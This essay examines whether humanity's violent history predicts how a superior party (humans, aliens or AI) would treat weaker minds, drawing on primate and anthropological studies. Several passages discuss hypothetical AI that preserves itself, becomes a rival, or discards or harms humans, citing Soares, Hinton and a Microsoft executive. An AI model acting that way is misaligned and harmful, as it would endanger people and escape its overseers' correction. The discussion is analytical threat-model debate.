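# Does a species' aggressive past predict how it will treat weaker or unfamiliar minds?

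## The argument from an aggressive past to future conduct

People have often killed, enslaved or displaced weaker peoples and animals when they had the power to do so. Many writers infer that any party with a comparable advantage will probably treat weaker beings the same way. Versions of this inference appear in debates about animals, extraterrestrial life and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Most are quick comparisons, with Columbus or factory farming, that skip the questions on which the forecast depends, namely why humans were violent and whether the same cause would operate in something that is not human.

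### Who makes the inference

The best-known statement of this argument as applied to aliens comes from the American geographer Jared Diamond, who wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1999 about astronomers hoping for a friendly chat with extraterrestrials. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) quotes the passage at length. Diamond allows that the astronomers may be right, but calls theirs the best case. He says the visitors might instead "behave the way we intelligent beings have behaved" on discovering unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. They might kill, infect, conquer or enslave people, stuff them for museums, or pickle their skulls for medical research.

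Diamond had been less guarded seven years earlier, in *The Third Chimpanzee* (1992). Humans already knew that the two chimpanzee species were very intelligent, he writes, yet people shot them, cut off their hands for trophies, caged them, injected them with the AIDS virus and took over their habitat. Diamond calls this response predictable, because explorers had regularly done much the same to technically less advanced humans, and he infers that advanced aliens "would surely treat us in the same way". He likens the astronomers who had beamed Earth's location into space to Atahualpa, the last Inca emperor, who described his capital's wealth to his Spanish captors and gave them guides for the journey. In a 2010 documentary, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared an alien visit to Columbus's arrival in America, as Heussner (2010) reported in *Stephen Hawking*.

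The change from "surely" to "might" matters because a warning about a possibility needs far less support than a prediction. Diamond's list also includes harms that don't require aggression. Most of the explorers who carried new diseases did not mean to spread them, and people can stuff a gorilla for a museum without hostility toward it.

The same fear about AI is now common. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, published by the campaign group Rise for Animals on 1 October 2026, says people are afraid that a smarter and more powerful entity will treat them as they treat the animals they have judged less intelligent. The article reports a television interview in which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, described AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal". One of the presenters said that she puts down poison for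 the ants in her kitchen but does not hate them. In Chile, El Mostrador's *Somos los neandertales* ("We are the Neanderthals", 2026) compares present-day humans to the Neanderthals and AI to the newcomers moving into their valleys.

Soares does not predict an aggressive AI. On The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, he said that AIs would not have to hate anyone. He argued that most objectives are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that humans could not survive most of the transformations. The Chilean column likewise allows that a superior intelligence might be less cruel and less tribal than people are. A comparison with ants or Neanderthals can therefore support an argument from inherited aggression or a different one from indifference. The argument from aggression needs more premises than the one from indifference, five in total.

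### The five premises

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when their bearers leave more offspring than others do, without anyone intending the result. An adaptation is a trait that spread in this way because of some effect it had. Thick fur, for example, spread among mammals in cold places because it kept them warm. Adaptive aggression is aggression that spread because it raised the aggressor's reproductive success in past conditions. The term implies no approval and refers only to past benefits, so an adaptation may now do its bearer nothing but harm.

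With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured aggression among human ancestors because it paid.
2. The disposition has outlasted the conditions that produced it.
3. Superiority removes the costs that held the disposition back.
4. Weaker or unfamiliar minds fall outside the norms that restrain it.
5. A successor shares the disposition.

The conclusion is that a party which becomes superior will probably use its advantage to harm or subjugate weaker and unfamiliar minds.

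Premise 1 supplies a cause for past aggression. Without one, a long list of massacres could reflect bad harvests, bad rulers or new weapons, and nobody could say what would carry over to a new case. Under Premise 2, that cause still operates today. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing a researcher on AI minds in November 2025, said in passing that humans are more aggressive than they should be in today's world because they were once apes. Genes change more slowly than societies, so a disposition can easily persist after it stops being useful. But it might persist either as a constant tendency or as a response triggered only by conditions such as threat or scarcity, and these would lead to very different forecasts.

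Superiority, in premise 3, means an advantage in capability large enough that one party can impose its will on another at little risk. Fear of injury or revenge keeps many quarrels between equals from turning violent, but it does not restrain a party whose opponent cannot hit back. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, described an extreme case on CNN, in which the gap between AI and humans came to resemble the gap between humans and chickens. The Israeli news site Srugim reported in September 2026 that Hinton thinks it would then be pointless to ask how to stop a system that wanted to be rid of people, and that the question would be how to make sure it never wanted to. In his example, the AI would have little reason to fear retaliation, but whether it would want to harm people remains open.

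Premise 4 depends on how norms work. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that members of a group enforce by approval, blame or punishment. Norms against killing and theft restrain people even where force would succeed, but they have usually protected a group's own members better than out-groups, meaning those the group does not count as members. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Beware Othering AIs* (Overcoming Bias, September 2026) includes a summary of the usual pattern, which he asked an AI model to write. According to the summary, people see out-groups as less fully human and more threatening, feel less empathy for them, and find hostility toward them easier to justify.

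Weakness and unfamiliarity do not always occur together, though. An infant is familiar but weaker than everyone around it, and norms protect it closely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), Hinton now cites a mother and her child as a case in which a more capable mind has a lasting motive to protect a weaker one. A foreign army may be wholly unfamiliar without being weak. Diamond's examples, the apes and the Incas, combine both properties, so they cannot show which one led to the harm.

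The first four premises concern one lineage on one planet. Premise 5 applies the human record to a successor. A successor is an agent or civilisation, either artificial or descended from present-day humans, that becomes more capable than present-day humans.

The argument works only if every premise that applies is true. If someone gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent, or about 41 per cent for the first four alone. The premises are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how premises that are each plausible can be unlikely to all be true. A low figure would not mean that the weak are safe, because a superior party could harm them for reasons unconnected with aggression. In that case the conclusion would be true even though this argument for it failed.

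### Three versions, by who is superior

When humans are the superior party, they are forecasting their own conduct from their own record. The weaker minds in this version of the argument include apes, farm animals and conquered peoples, and some writers now add AI systems. The historian Dagomar Degroot (2026), for example, considers in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* the possibility that machine intelligences are becoming so capable that their exploitation echoes imperialism and colonialism.

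Robert Long, founder of the AI welfare research nonprofit Eleos AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that humans are bad at understanding and caring about minds different from their own, especially when there is a lot of money in not caring. His example is the chicken industry. He suspects that if people had been asked a century ago whether they wanted chickens raised as they are now, they would have promised to make it illegal, yet economic forces led them there anyway. Long thinks the comparison with AI is limited, because farmers had little control over what animals want, whereas what an AI system wants is "a lot more up for grabs".

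The version about humans' own future conduct is the only one that doesn't need premise 5, since nobody has to show that humans inherited, copied or separately evolved a human disposition. The first four premises are enough, at least for people much like those alive today. Descendants greatly changed by technology or further evolution would count as successors, so the argument would need premise 5 for them.

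The version about AI puts humans on the weaker side. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, observes that people keep rabbits as pets, and mostly not tigers, because they can restrain a rabbit. With AI, he argues, humans will spend the rest of their lives sleeping next to the tiger. That image establishes only AI's superiority. Unlike a tiger, which descends from predators, an AI system has no ancestors that fought over food or territory, so premise 5 needs some other explanation of how human aggression would pass to AI.

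How developers make these systems therefore matters to the argument. Most of the leading ones are large language models. Developers first train a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The network picks up facts, styles of reasoning and patterns of conduct from that writing. Developers then adjust it towards behaviour they have chosen, for instance by having people or other models score its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. Some developers write down what they are aiming for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does so in a document it calls a constitution, where it encourages Claude to behave like a conscientious objector when it disagrees with its instructions.

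Those who accept premise 5 for AI tend to point to the human writing it is trained on. Rise for Animals argues that AI has already absorbed the principle that a gap in ability permits exploitation, and that it could apply this principle to humans. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, an opinion article of September 2026, the head of Microsoft's AI division objects to the passage on conscientious objection. He expects that an AI trained to act like a human will probably adopt the human instinct for self-preservation and prove "more likely a rival" than a fellow traveller. However, saying that an AI will try to preserve itself is a weaker claim than saying it will be aggressive, and an AI could compete with humans for computing power without violence.

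The case for superiority is fairly strong for an advanced civilisation elsewhere. Baum and colleagues note that humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation they meet has probably been around much longer. One that could reach Earth, or signal to it, would already have abilities that humans lack, so contact would go largely as the aliens wished. Such a civilisation is not a successor in the ordinary sense, but it fills the same place in the argument. Premise 5 then depends on convergence, meaning that separate evolution on another world would have had to produce a similar disposition, and one that lasted. It may not have lasted, because civilisations that do not cooperate may tend to destroy themselves, and those old enough to explore the galaxy may therefore have left aggression behind. Baum and colleagues describe this possibility but also cite reasons to suspect that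 evolution could take a less desirable course, and they attach no probabilities to either outcome.

### Dominance or conditions

Two broad views of why the strong behave as they do underlie the disagreements over individual premises. One view is that behaviour is driven by dominance, meaning priority over others won and held by force or threat. People who hold this view regard the pursuit of dominance as a lasting trait of creatures that evolved by competing. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, extends the view to machines. It imagines two nations run by AI. One devotes itself to the pleasures of its human population, while the other spends less on its humans and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its humans. The article grants that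 AI may have no intrinsic desire to dominate, but adds that "humans certainly do" and could bring that desire to any partnership with machines.

On the other view, how a species treats weaker or unfamiliar minds depends on conditions, norms and institutions. Aggression is then a disposition expressed only in response to certain cues, such as threat or scarcity. People who hold this view attribute much of the peace that strong parties keep to institutions, meaning lasting systems of rules with some means of enforcement, such as courts, treaties or property law. In a cultural variant of this view, Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that whatever makes humans unusually decent to one another lies in their culture, which they are now passing on to AI much as they pass it on to children. He recalls that defenders of American slavery wrongly predicted that freed slaves would kill everyone. The psychologist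 Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun are also close to this view, since both deny that intelligence by itself brings a wish to dominate.

Most people on either side could accept premise 1. They disagree about what survived of the disposition and what triggers it. If dominance drives conduct, either side should turn violent wherever it gains a large enough advantage. If conditions and institutions determine conduct, equally strong parties should behave very differently under different rules, and a party that has been violent should stop when its circumstances change.

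## What makes aggression adaptive

Both sides can accept premise 1, that aggression was adaptive among human ancestors, partly because it does not specify which kind of aggression helped, or whom it helped. Biologists have good evidence that some kinds of killing raise the killer's reproductive success in some animals. They have much less evidence that aggression in general does, and the evidence about human ancestors is indirect.

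### What a biologist has to show

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, and *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* uses this definition. Whether an aggressive act is adaptive depends instead on its effect on reproduction. In *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence*, the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes (2016) argues that evolution has shaped almost everything but very few things are adaptive strategies. He says that anyone who calls lethal violence adaptive has to demonstrate that it brought specific benefits in an evolutionary context. This means showing that aggressors left more offspring than they otherwise would have, even after accounting for injuries and deaths. The tendency must also be partly heritable for selection to spread it.

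Infanticide is the clearest case of adaptive aggression. According to *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, a male who kills another male's infant can gain if the mother becomes ready to mate sooner than if she had raised it to weaning. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the young cubs of the males they drove out. The same review describes the killing of females as probably maladaptive, which makes sense because a dead female cannot bear the killer's offspring. One species can therefore show both killing that selection favoured and killing that it did not.

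Aggression may be adaptive for the animals that start a fight but not for those that do the fighting. *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal* (Johnstone, Cant and colleagues, 2020) reports that female banded mongooses start fights with rival groups and gain genetic benefits from them, while the males suffer the harm.

Dominance is a relationship, and aggression is only one way to establish it. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) describes how a male chimpanzee, gorilla or savanna baboon becomes the alpha by defeating other males one at a time. An alpha male bonobo usually owes his position to his mother's support, and human leaders depend on coalitions. Aggression can also occur without producing dominance, as when chimpanzees kill a neighbour, which removes a rival without gaining them a subordinate.

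Cruelty means wanting a victim to suffer or enjoying the suffering. Natural selection responds to the consequences of behavior, so aggression can be adaptive without being cruel, and cruelty doesn't always benefit the person who inflicts it. Harm can also be a by-product, as when a fight over food leads to a death that none of the fighters intended.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

Reactive aggression is a heated response to threat or provocation, as when an insult leads to a punch. Proactive aggression is a planned attack made for gain, such as an ambush. Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both types involve the same parts of the brain but different connections between those parts. He concludes that selection can change either type without changing the other. Breeders can produce rats that are more prone to proactive aggression and less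 prone to reactive aggression, and he thinks human evolution produced the same combination.

In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, Wrangham (2017) describes humans as having a high propensity for proactive aggression, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos, but a low propensity for reactive aggression, closer to that of bonobos. Wrangham's 2019 article puts the frequency of aggressive conflict within human groups at roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of that among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

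Wrangham proposes that language allowed weaker men to conspire against domineering ones and execute them. Over some 300,000 years, this would have selected against men who were quick to attack. If he is right, humans became calmer because they were good at planned killing. He concedes that the timing of language is speculative and that the hypothesis is hard to test. The distinction between reactive and planned aggression is also disputed because, as *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes, one person can show both. That is a good reason not to sort people into two types, but the two tendencies can still vary separately.

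The distinction matters for the argument from an aggressive past because a much stronger party has little to fear from the weak, so a hot temper would rarely lead it to attack. Premise 3, that superiority removes the deterrents to aggression, holds only for a party that would attack for gain. The everyday peacefulness of human groups is therefore weak evidence about how humans behave when they hold all the power.

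### The Ngogo chimpanzees

The best direct evidence that killing rivals can be adaptive comes from chimpanzees, which together with bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. Male chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups together, usually when they greatly outnumber the victim, a pattern central to the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. Researchers had long argued that this behaviour is adaptive without measuring its effect on reproduction. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) measured that effect for one community, at Ngogo in Uganda's Kibale National Park.

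Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed at least 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, enlarging their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent. Wood and colleagues compared the three years before the expansion with three years starting in February 2010, eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land. They left this gap to allow for the length of a pregnancy.

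| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Births can rise because a group has more females of breeding age, so the researchers also compared birth rates age by age. They estimated that a female was about 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion as before it (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 4.0), and that an infant's risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it (interval 1.5 to 21.5). The direction of the change is fairly certain, but its size is not. The percentages correspond to roughly six deaths before and three after, so two or three more deaths in the later period would have made the difference much smaller.

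Extra land could have had this effect because females had more to eat and fewer competitors for it, and because fewer neighbours were left to kill their infants. Attacks by outsiders are a major cause of infant death in chimpanzees. Males did nearly all of the killing, and they benefited too, because males of the group fathered all of its offspring.

A rival explanation for the rise in births is that the trees bore more fruit. Fruit had become more plentiful at Ngogo over the long term, for reasons unrelated to any killing, and well-fed females have more young. Wood and colleagues compared the proportion of trees in fruit each month over the 36 months before the expansion and the 36 months after. They found no increase (P = 0.979), and fruit was, if anything, slightly scarcer afterwards. The comparison covered the land the group already held before the expansion, according to ASU News' *Lethal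 aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births*, so the newly taken land is the likely source of extra food. The researchers also considered whether females were conceiving sooner because they had lost infants. That would raise the number of births, but infant deaths fell as births rose.

These tests address the rival explanations that the researchers thought of, and a control group would have helped with the others. The ideal control would have been a similar community, observed over the same years, that took no land or gained land without killing anyone. Without one, the improvement could partly reflect an unusually deadly period for infants before 2009, since unusually bad periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers also observed only one expansion, regardless of how many births they recorded. They compared the community with its own past,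 and did not compare males who joined the attacks with males who stayed behind. The results therefore show that the group benefited, but not that the males most eager to kill had the most offspring.

Studies at two other sites offer partial support. Females at Gombe in Tanzania were more fertile when their group held a larger territory, and females in the Taï forest were more fertile in groups with more males, though neither study tied the benefit to killing. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson has argued in a book that human disturbance explains chimpanzee killing. Ngogo is hard to reconcile with his argument, because its chimpanzees kill often and live in relatively undisturbed forest with no people settled along their border. But Ngogo is also unusually large. It had 154 members in early 2010 and later grew to about 200 before splitting into two groups at war with each other, as Live Science's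 *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reported. A typical community would have fewer males to attack its neighbours and might gain less from doing so.

Kevin Langergraber, one of the study's authors, told ASU News that the benefits suggest an evolved, adaptive behaviour. Michael Wilson, a chimpanzee researcher who did not take part, said more cautiously in Live Science's *A decade-long chimp war ended in a baby boom for the victors* that killing neighbours is adaptive "under certain conditions". Wilson's wording fits the evidence better, because one episode can show that killing sometimes brings benefits, but not how often it does. Wood and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happened in human evolution.

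### Why "an aggressive species" is not one trait

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, tested whether aggression is a single trait, so that animals that squabble more also kill more. They studied 100 kinds of wild, group-living primates, including humans, and separated five types of aggression: mild aggression within groups, mild aggression between groups, the killing of adults within a group, the killing of adults from other groups, and infanticide. Mild aggression included threats, chases, pushes and bites that did not endanger life. They then tested which types had evolved together, accounting for how closely the species are related.

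The three kinds of killing were moderately correlated, at 0.44 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The strongest correlation was between killing adults inside the group and killing adults outside it. The link held for killing by males but was mostly weak for killing by females. Correlations between mild aggression and killing ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and none met the researchers' standard for a real relationship. Adding diet, group size, territoriality and other differences between species to the analysis changed the results little.

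The data on killing are crude. Majolo and colleagues could record only whether it had ever occurred in a species, so a monkey species with one known killing counts the same as the chimpanzee. Some species may look harmless because nobody has watched them for long enough. The ranges around the estimates are also wide, so there could still be a modest link between mild aggression and killing that the analysis missed.

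Even so, the result weakens any argument that measures a species' danger by adding up every sort of conflict in its past, because how often a primate squabbles is a poor guide to whether it kills. A narrower inference from past killing still holds, since a lineage that kills in one way is more likely to kill in another. Humans commit all three kinds of killing that the researchers studied.

Even that narrower inference applies only within a species. Majolo and colleagues, like Wood and colleagues, counted only attacks on members of the attackers' own species. A chimpanzee that kills a neighbour removes a competitor for fruit and mates. A gorilla in a museum or a hen in a cage was never that kind of rival to the people who put it there. If selection favoured killing rivals, that helps predict how a species treats rivals, but extending the prediction to every weaker mind requires more argument.

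### Bonobos and the common ancestor

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they treat neighbouring groups very differently. When groups meet, they often stay together for long periods, groom each other and share food, and they do so more often when food is abundant. Aggression is also common at these meetings and sometimes causes injuries, but decades of fieldwork had produced no description of a lethal attack between groups.

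In August 2024, an infant bonobo died after an encounter between two groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male chased and attacked Rose, a female from the other group. Fifteen minutes later, observers saw a juvenile from the attackers' group carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, who had no visible injuries. The juvenile's adolescent brother then took the infant, dragged her along the ground and dropped her from about three metres. Chapman, the mother of the juvenile and the adolescent, carried the infant from that afternoon and held her to her nipples the next morning. The infant died that day, and Chapman carried the body for two more days.

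Gareta García and colleagues interpret the death as a by-product of the attack. Nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and Chapman's behaviour looked more like adoption. The cause of death is uncertain, although the adolescent's rough handling may have been decisive. This single event, which happened partly out of the observers' sight, shows that bonobos can gang up on an outsider with fatal results, and the researchers warn against a simple division into aggressive chimpanzees and peaceful bonobos. But it is very different from the repeated killings at Ngogo. Bonobos also show that one kind of aggression can be common without another. They quarrel within their groups far more often than humans do, yet there is no clear evidence that they kill deliberately.

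Whether chimpanzees or bonobos are the better guide to human ancestors depends partly on what the last common ancestor of all three species was like. It probably lived six or seven million years ago. Wrangham thinks it resembled a chimpanzee and that bonobos changed later, as females became able to form coalitions against domineering males. If so, humans could have inherited coalitionary killing from that ancestor.

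Ferguson disagrees in comments that Horgan published in *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*. He points to *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a species from about 4.4 million years ago that may or may not be a direct human ancestor. Its teeth show almost no sign of fighting between males, and its males were only slightly larger than its females. These fossils are decent evidence against frequent one-on-one fights between males. They are weaker evidence against group attacks on a lone victim, because large canines matter less in such attacks, and modern humans kill each other despite having small canines.

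*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers have similar rates of killing between groups, but that researchers cannot know whether this killing was inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately. Premise 1 could be true either way, because selection might have favoured killing in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line. If the killing evolved separately, the chimpanzee evidence would be less direct, since it would show only what certain conditions can favour. Separate origins would also slightly support the version of the argument about extraterrestrials, which requires the same disposition to evolve more than once.

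### Estimates of lethal violence in human ancestors

Another way to study human ancestors is to estimate how many of them were killed by their own species. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of deaths in each species that were caused by its own members. They then used the mammalian family tree to predict the share for humans from the shares for related species, including Neanderthals.

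Gómez and colleagues predicted that 2 per cent of human deaths would be killings by other humans, compared with a mammalian average of 0.3 per cent for killings within a species. Their estimate for the ancestral ape was 1.8 per cent. In records from more than 600 human populations, the rates for prehistoric bands and tribes were close to the prediction, while chiefdoms had much higher rates and state societies had lower ones. The researchers concluded that humans inherited a propensity for violence from their mammalian ancestors and that culture can raise or lower the level of violence.

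Majolo and colleagues later criticised their measure for combining war, murder, execution and infanticide, which have different functions. The resulting ranking can be odd. A chart reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) ranks the meerkat as the most violent mammal, with more than 19 per cent of deaths caused by other meerkats. Few people would take this as evidence that meerkats would attempt conquest if they became powerful.

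Ferguson's main objection is that an ability to kill is not the same as an innate tendency to kill. A steady violent death rate of 2 per cent would fit either one. He also distinguishes killing from war, which is collective, and argues that the figures are evidence against constant ancient warfare. Other writers had cited violent death rates of 15 to 25 per cent to support that idea. Fuentes also accepts the 2 per cent figure, and attributes the later rise to political complexity and inequality rather than to an inherited urge.

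Fuentes is less fair when he attacks Gómez and colleagues for describing violence as an adaptive strategy. They did write that, but immediately added that violence need not be adaptive in all situations and that its benefits depend on ecological and cultural context.

Bones and death records are also hard to compare. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* used one database of injuries on ancient skeletons and another of violent deaths in living societies, and concluded that their absolute rates could not be compared. Gómez and colleagues counted deaths in both kinds of record, which makes the records more comparable. But they found much more lethal violence in present-day bands and tribes than in prehistoric ones, and they acknowledge that this may be partly because mortality data from living people are more detailed.

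A more basic limitation for premise 1 is that a death rate does not show who benefited from the deaths. The estimate makes it likely that human ancestors killed each other more often than most mammals do, but the evidence that such killing benefited the killers still comes mainly from other animals. The case for premise 1 is therefore reasonable for planned, low-risk killing of rivals, but much weaker for a general drive to aggression.

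### What "adaptive" does not imply

An adaptive behaviour can depend on circumstances. Female rats that have never given birth kill virtually all the unfamiliar pups they meet, whereas mothers kill virtually none, according to *Killing behaviors in rodents*. Virgin female mice usually ignore or care for such pups, but more than half attack after only three hours without food, even though their genes have not changed. Selection can favour a rule for when to attack as readily as a constant urge to attack. The main question about premise 2 is which of these humans inherited, and scarcity seems to matter for people too.

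Aggression can be adaptive even if it is rare. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that, across nine communities, attacks between groups killed between 69 and 287 of every 100,000 individuals a year. The Ngogo chimpanzees, a very large community, carried out 21 known killings in about a decade, or roughly two a year. Selection can favour a rare act if it brings a large gain at little risk. Long periods of peace are therefore hard to interpret, because they can occur whether or not a species has evolved a readiness to kill.

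Finally, aggression that was once adaptive may no longer be. Wilson told Live Science that a male chimpanzee who meets a male from a neighbouring group can benefit only by taking his territory or his life. People who meet a stranger may be able to trade with him or marry into his family. Wilson thinks the benefits of dealing with other groups have grown so large, and war so damaging, that "it's generally a pretty dumb idea to start a war". Both reasons are much weaker when the other party has nothing to trade and cannot fight back.

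## Standing drive or conditional response

Two species could each have a long history of killing their neighbours, but for different reasons. One might have a fixed drive to attack outsiders whenever it meets them, while the other attacks only when outsiders threaten it or compete with it for scarce food. If both have always lived with threat and scarcity, their histories will look the same. But if food becomes plentiful and the threats disappear, the first species will go on killing while the second mostly stops.

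A longer record of aggression helps distinguish a standing drive from a conditional response only if it includes times when conditions changed. Suppose that two species both attack in 80 per cent of encounters under threat. In safe conditions, the driven species still attacks in 80 per cent, but the responsive species attacks in only 10 per cent. A thousand encounters under threat would leave an observer as uncertain as before about which species was involved, because either would produce that record with the same probability. But the responsive species would be four and a half times as likely as the driven one to be peaceful in a single safe encounter (90 per cent against 20), and about twenty times as likely to be peaceful in two, if one encounter did not influence the other.

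Premise 2, that the disposition has outlasted the conditions that produced it, is true of both species, since both still carry the inherited tendency. But the argument from an aggressive past needs the stronger claim that the tendency still produces attacks in the new conditions. The responsive species has a conditional disposition, an evolved tendency that is expressed only when certain cues are present. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity.

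### Water fleas and strangers

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell make the fullest case that human hostility to outsiders is conditional. Their argument, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, begins with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it. A lineage that can produce both forms suits more environments than one that always produces the same form.

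Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusivist morality, which limits moral concern to the group's own members, develops in a similar way. They argue that people become exclusivist when they detect cues that, in the ancestral past, accompanied attack or exploitation by outsiders, competition for resources, or infectious disease. Without those cues, hostility to outsiders weakens. Unlike fleas, people can also learn of a threat from what others say about a neighbouring group. This spares them from finding out by being attacked, but makes false alarms more likely.

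A conditional response has an advantage only if hostility, like armour, has drawbacks. Hostile groups lose trade, marriage partners and allies, and get into more fights that damage both sides. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that early human groups traded over long distances, intermarried and formed military alliances. Groups that could be hostile in some conditions and cooperative in others would have done better than groups that could only be hostile. Buchanan and Powell first compare the mechanism to a toggle, but allow that a dial may be a better comparison, because a morality can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others.

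Their case would hold even if selection had not favoured this flexibility. The earliest humans may have lived in tiny families and cooperated with everyone they met, since nearly all of them were relatives. As groups grew and encountered rivals, cultures that restricted cooperation to insiders would have replaced those that did not. People would still have ended up able to limit cooperation to insiders or extend it to outsiders. Buchanan and Powell think this history less likely than one of large, competing groups, partly because they think, as Wrangham does, that bonobos became peaceful later.

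The absence of hostility may not benefit outsiders much, however. Buchanan and Powell note that favouritism towards one's own group varies less between cultures than hostility to other groups does. They also expect that peace between ancestral groups rested more on self-interest than on concern for outsiders. If so, a group that feels safe may be indifferent to a party with nothing to trade, and a much weaker party may have little to trade.

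### Real threats and believed threats

Buchanan and Powell draw three hypotheses from this account:

1. Inclusivist morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions in which human morality evolved.
2. Gains in inclusiveness can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have.
3. Ordinary cognitive biases and poor ways of spreading information can create that belief when it is false, especially if powerful people have an interest in spreading it.

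The evidence for the luxury-good hypothesis is mostly historical. Large-scale condemnation of slavery and concern for animals roughly followed the rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Racist and xenophobic behaviour increases in severe downturns, and distrust of outsiders grows in war zones and failed states. But wealth, literacy, printing and free expression all increased together in Britain, so the effect of material security cannot be isolated from this history. Buchanan and Powell claim only that favourable conditions are necessary, so a prosperous society that keeps slaves is not a counterexample to their theory. They say the campaign against slavery also needed a literate public and a government that responded to it.

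They also cite experiments by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who has stated beforehand which offers they would refuse. If the offer is refused, both get nothing. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. This is decent evidence that institutions affect how people treat strangers, but only indirect evidence about violence, because the game measures how people share money.

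The second hypothesis requires only a belief in danger, and Buchanan and Powell explain why such beliefs form easily. For an ancestral human, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a missed opportunity. If the first mistake were a hundred times as harmful as the second, for example, caution would be the better policy whenever the chance of danger was above about 1 per cent. Selection would then have favoured people who often feared harmless strangers. People also tend to generalise to a whole group from one outsider's violent act, but not from a kind one.

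Political leaders have exploited these tendencies. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as a bacillus and as plague-carrying rats, which aroused fear of disease and made the victims seem less than human. A Third Reich manual told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to racial comrades. Eugenicists used similar language about members of their own societies, describing them as carriers of hereditary disease and calculating their financial cost.

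A false belief in danger can also become true. Leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan who thought nations were locked in a struggle for survival concluded that they had to strike first. Their wars made the world as dangerous as they had believed, and their opponents became more brutal too, bombing German and Japanese civilians.

These cases matter for any forecast about a superior party because a large advantage in power removes real threats far more reliably than imagined ones. German Jews posed no military danger to the German state, yet it persecuted them as a threat. A disposition that responds to threat therefore won't necessarily stay dormant when the strong have nothing to fear from the weak.

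Allowing for imagined threats makes the theory harder to test, though. If a secure society turns cruel, its members may have believed they were in danger. If a society stays hostile after conditions improve, Buchanan and Powell can point to cultural inertia, as they do with the honour culture that livestock herders brought to the American South. They reply that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard for judging theories, and that what matters is whether their model helps explain what happened. That may be enough for a historian, but a forecaster needs a cue that is measurable before the violence starts. Surveys of how much danger people see in an out-group might provide one.

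### The evoconservative case

Buchanan and Powell use "evoconservatives" for writers who hold that evolution made human moral concern narrow and that culture can do little to widen it. The best argument for this view starts from the fact that large groups of unrelated people cannot keep cooperating unless someone punishes those who take the benefits without contributing. Punishing is a burden, so each member would prefer to leave it to others. Some theorists think only competition between groups could have solved this problem, with groups that punished freeloaders replacing those that did not. Such competition is strong enough only if groups often fight deadly conflicts and the losers are killed, scattered or absorbed.

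If this account is right, war made human altruism possible, and that altruism was for insiders from the start. A group that tolerated freeloaders or was generous to its rivals would have weakened itself. Psychological evidence fits this history. Children begin to favour their own group at around three, the bias appears across cultures, and adults show it automatically. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt concludes that love within groups "may be the most we can accomplish". The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner apply similar reasoning to international law and argue against basing it on equal concern for all people.

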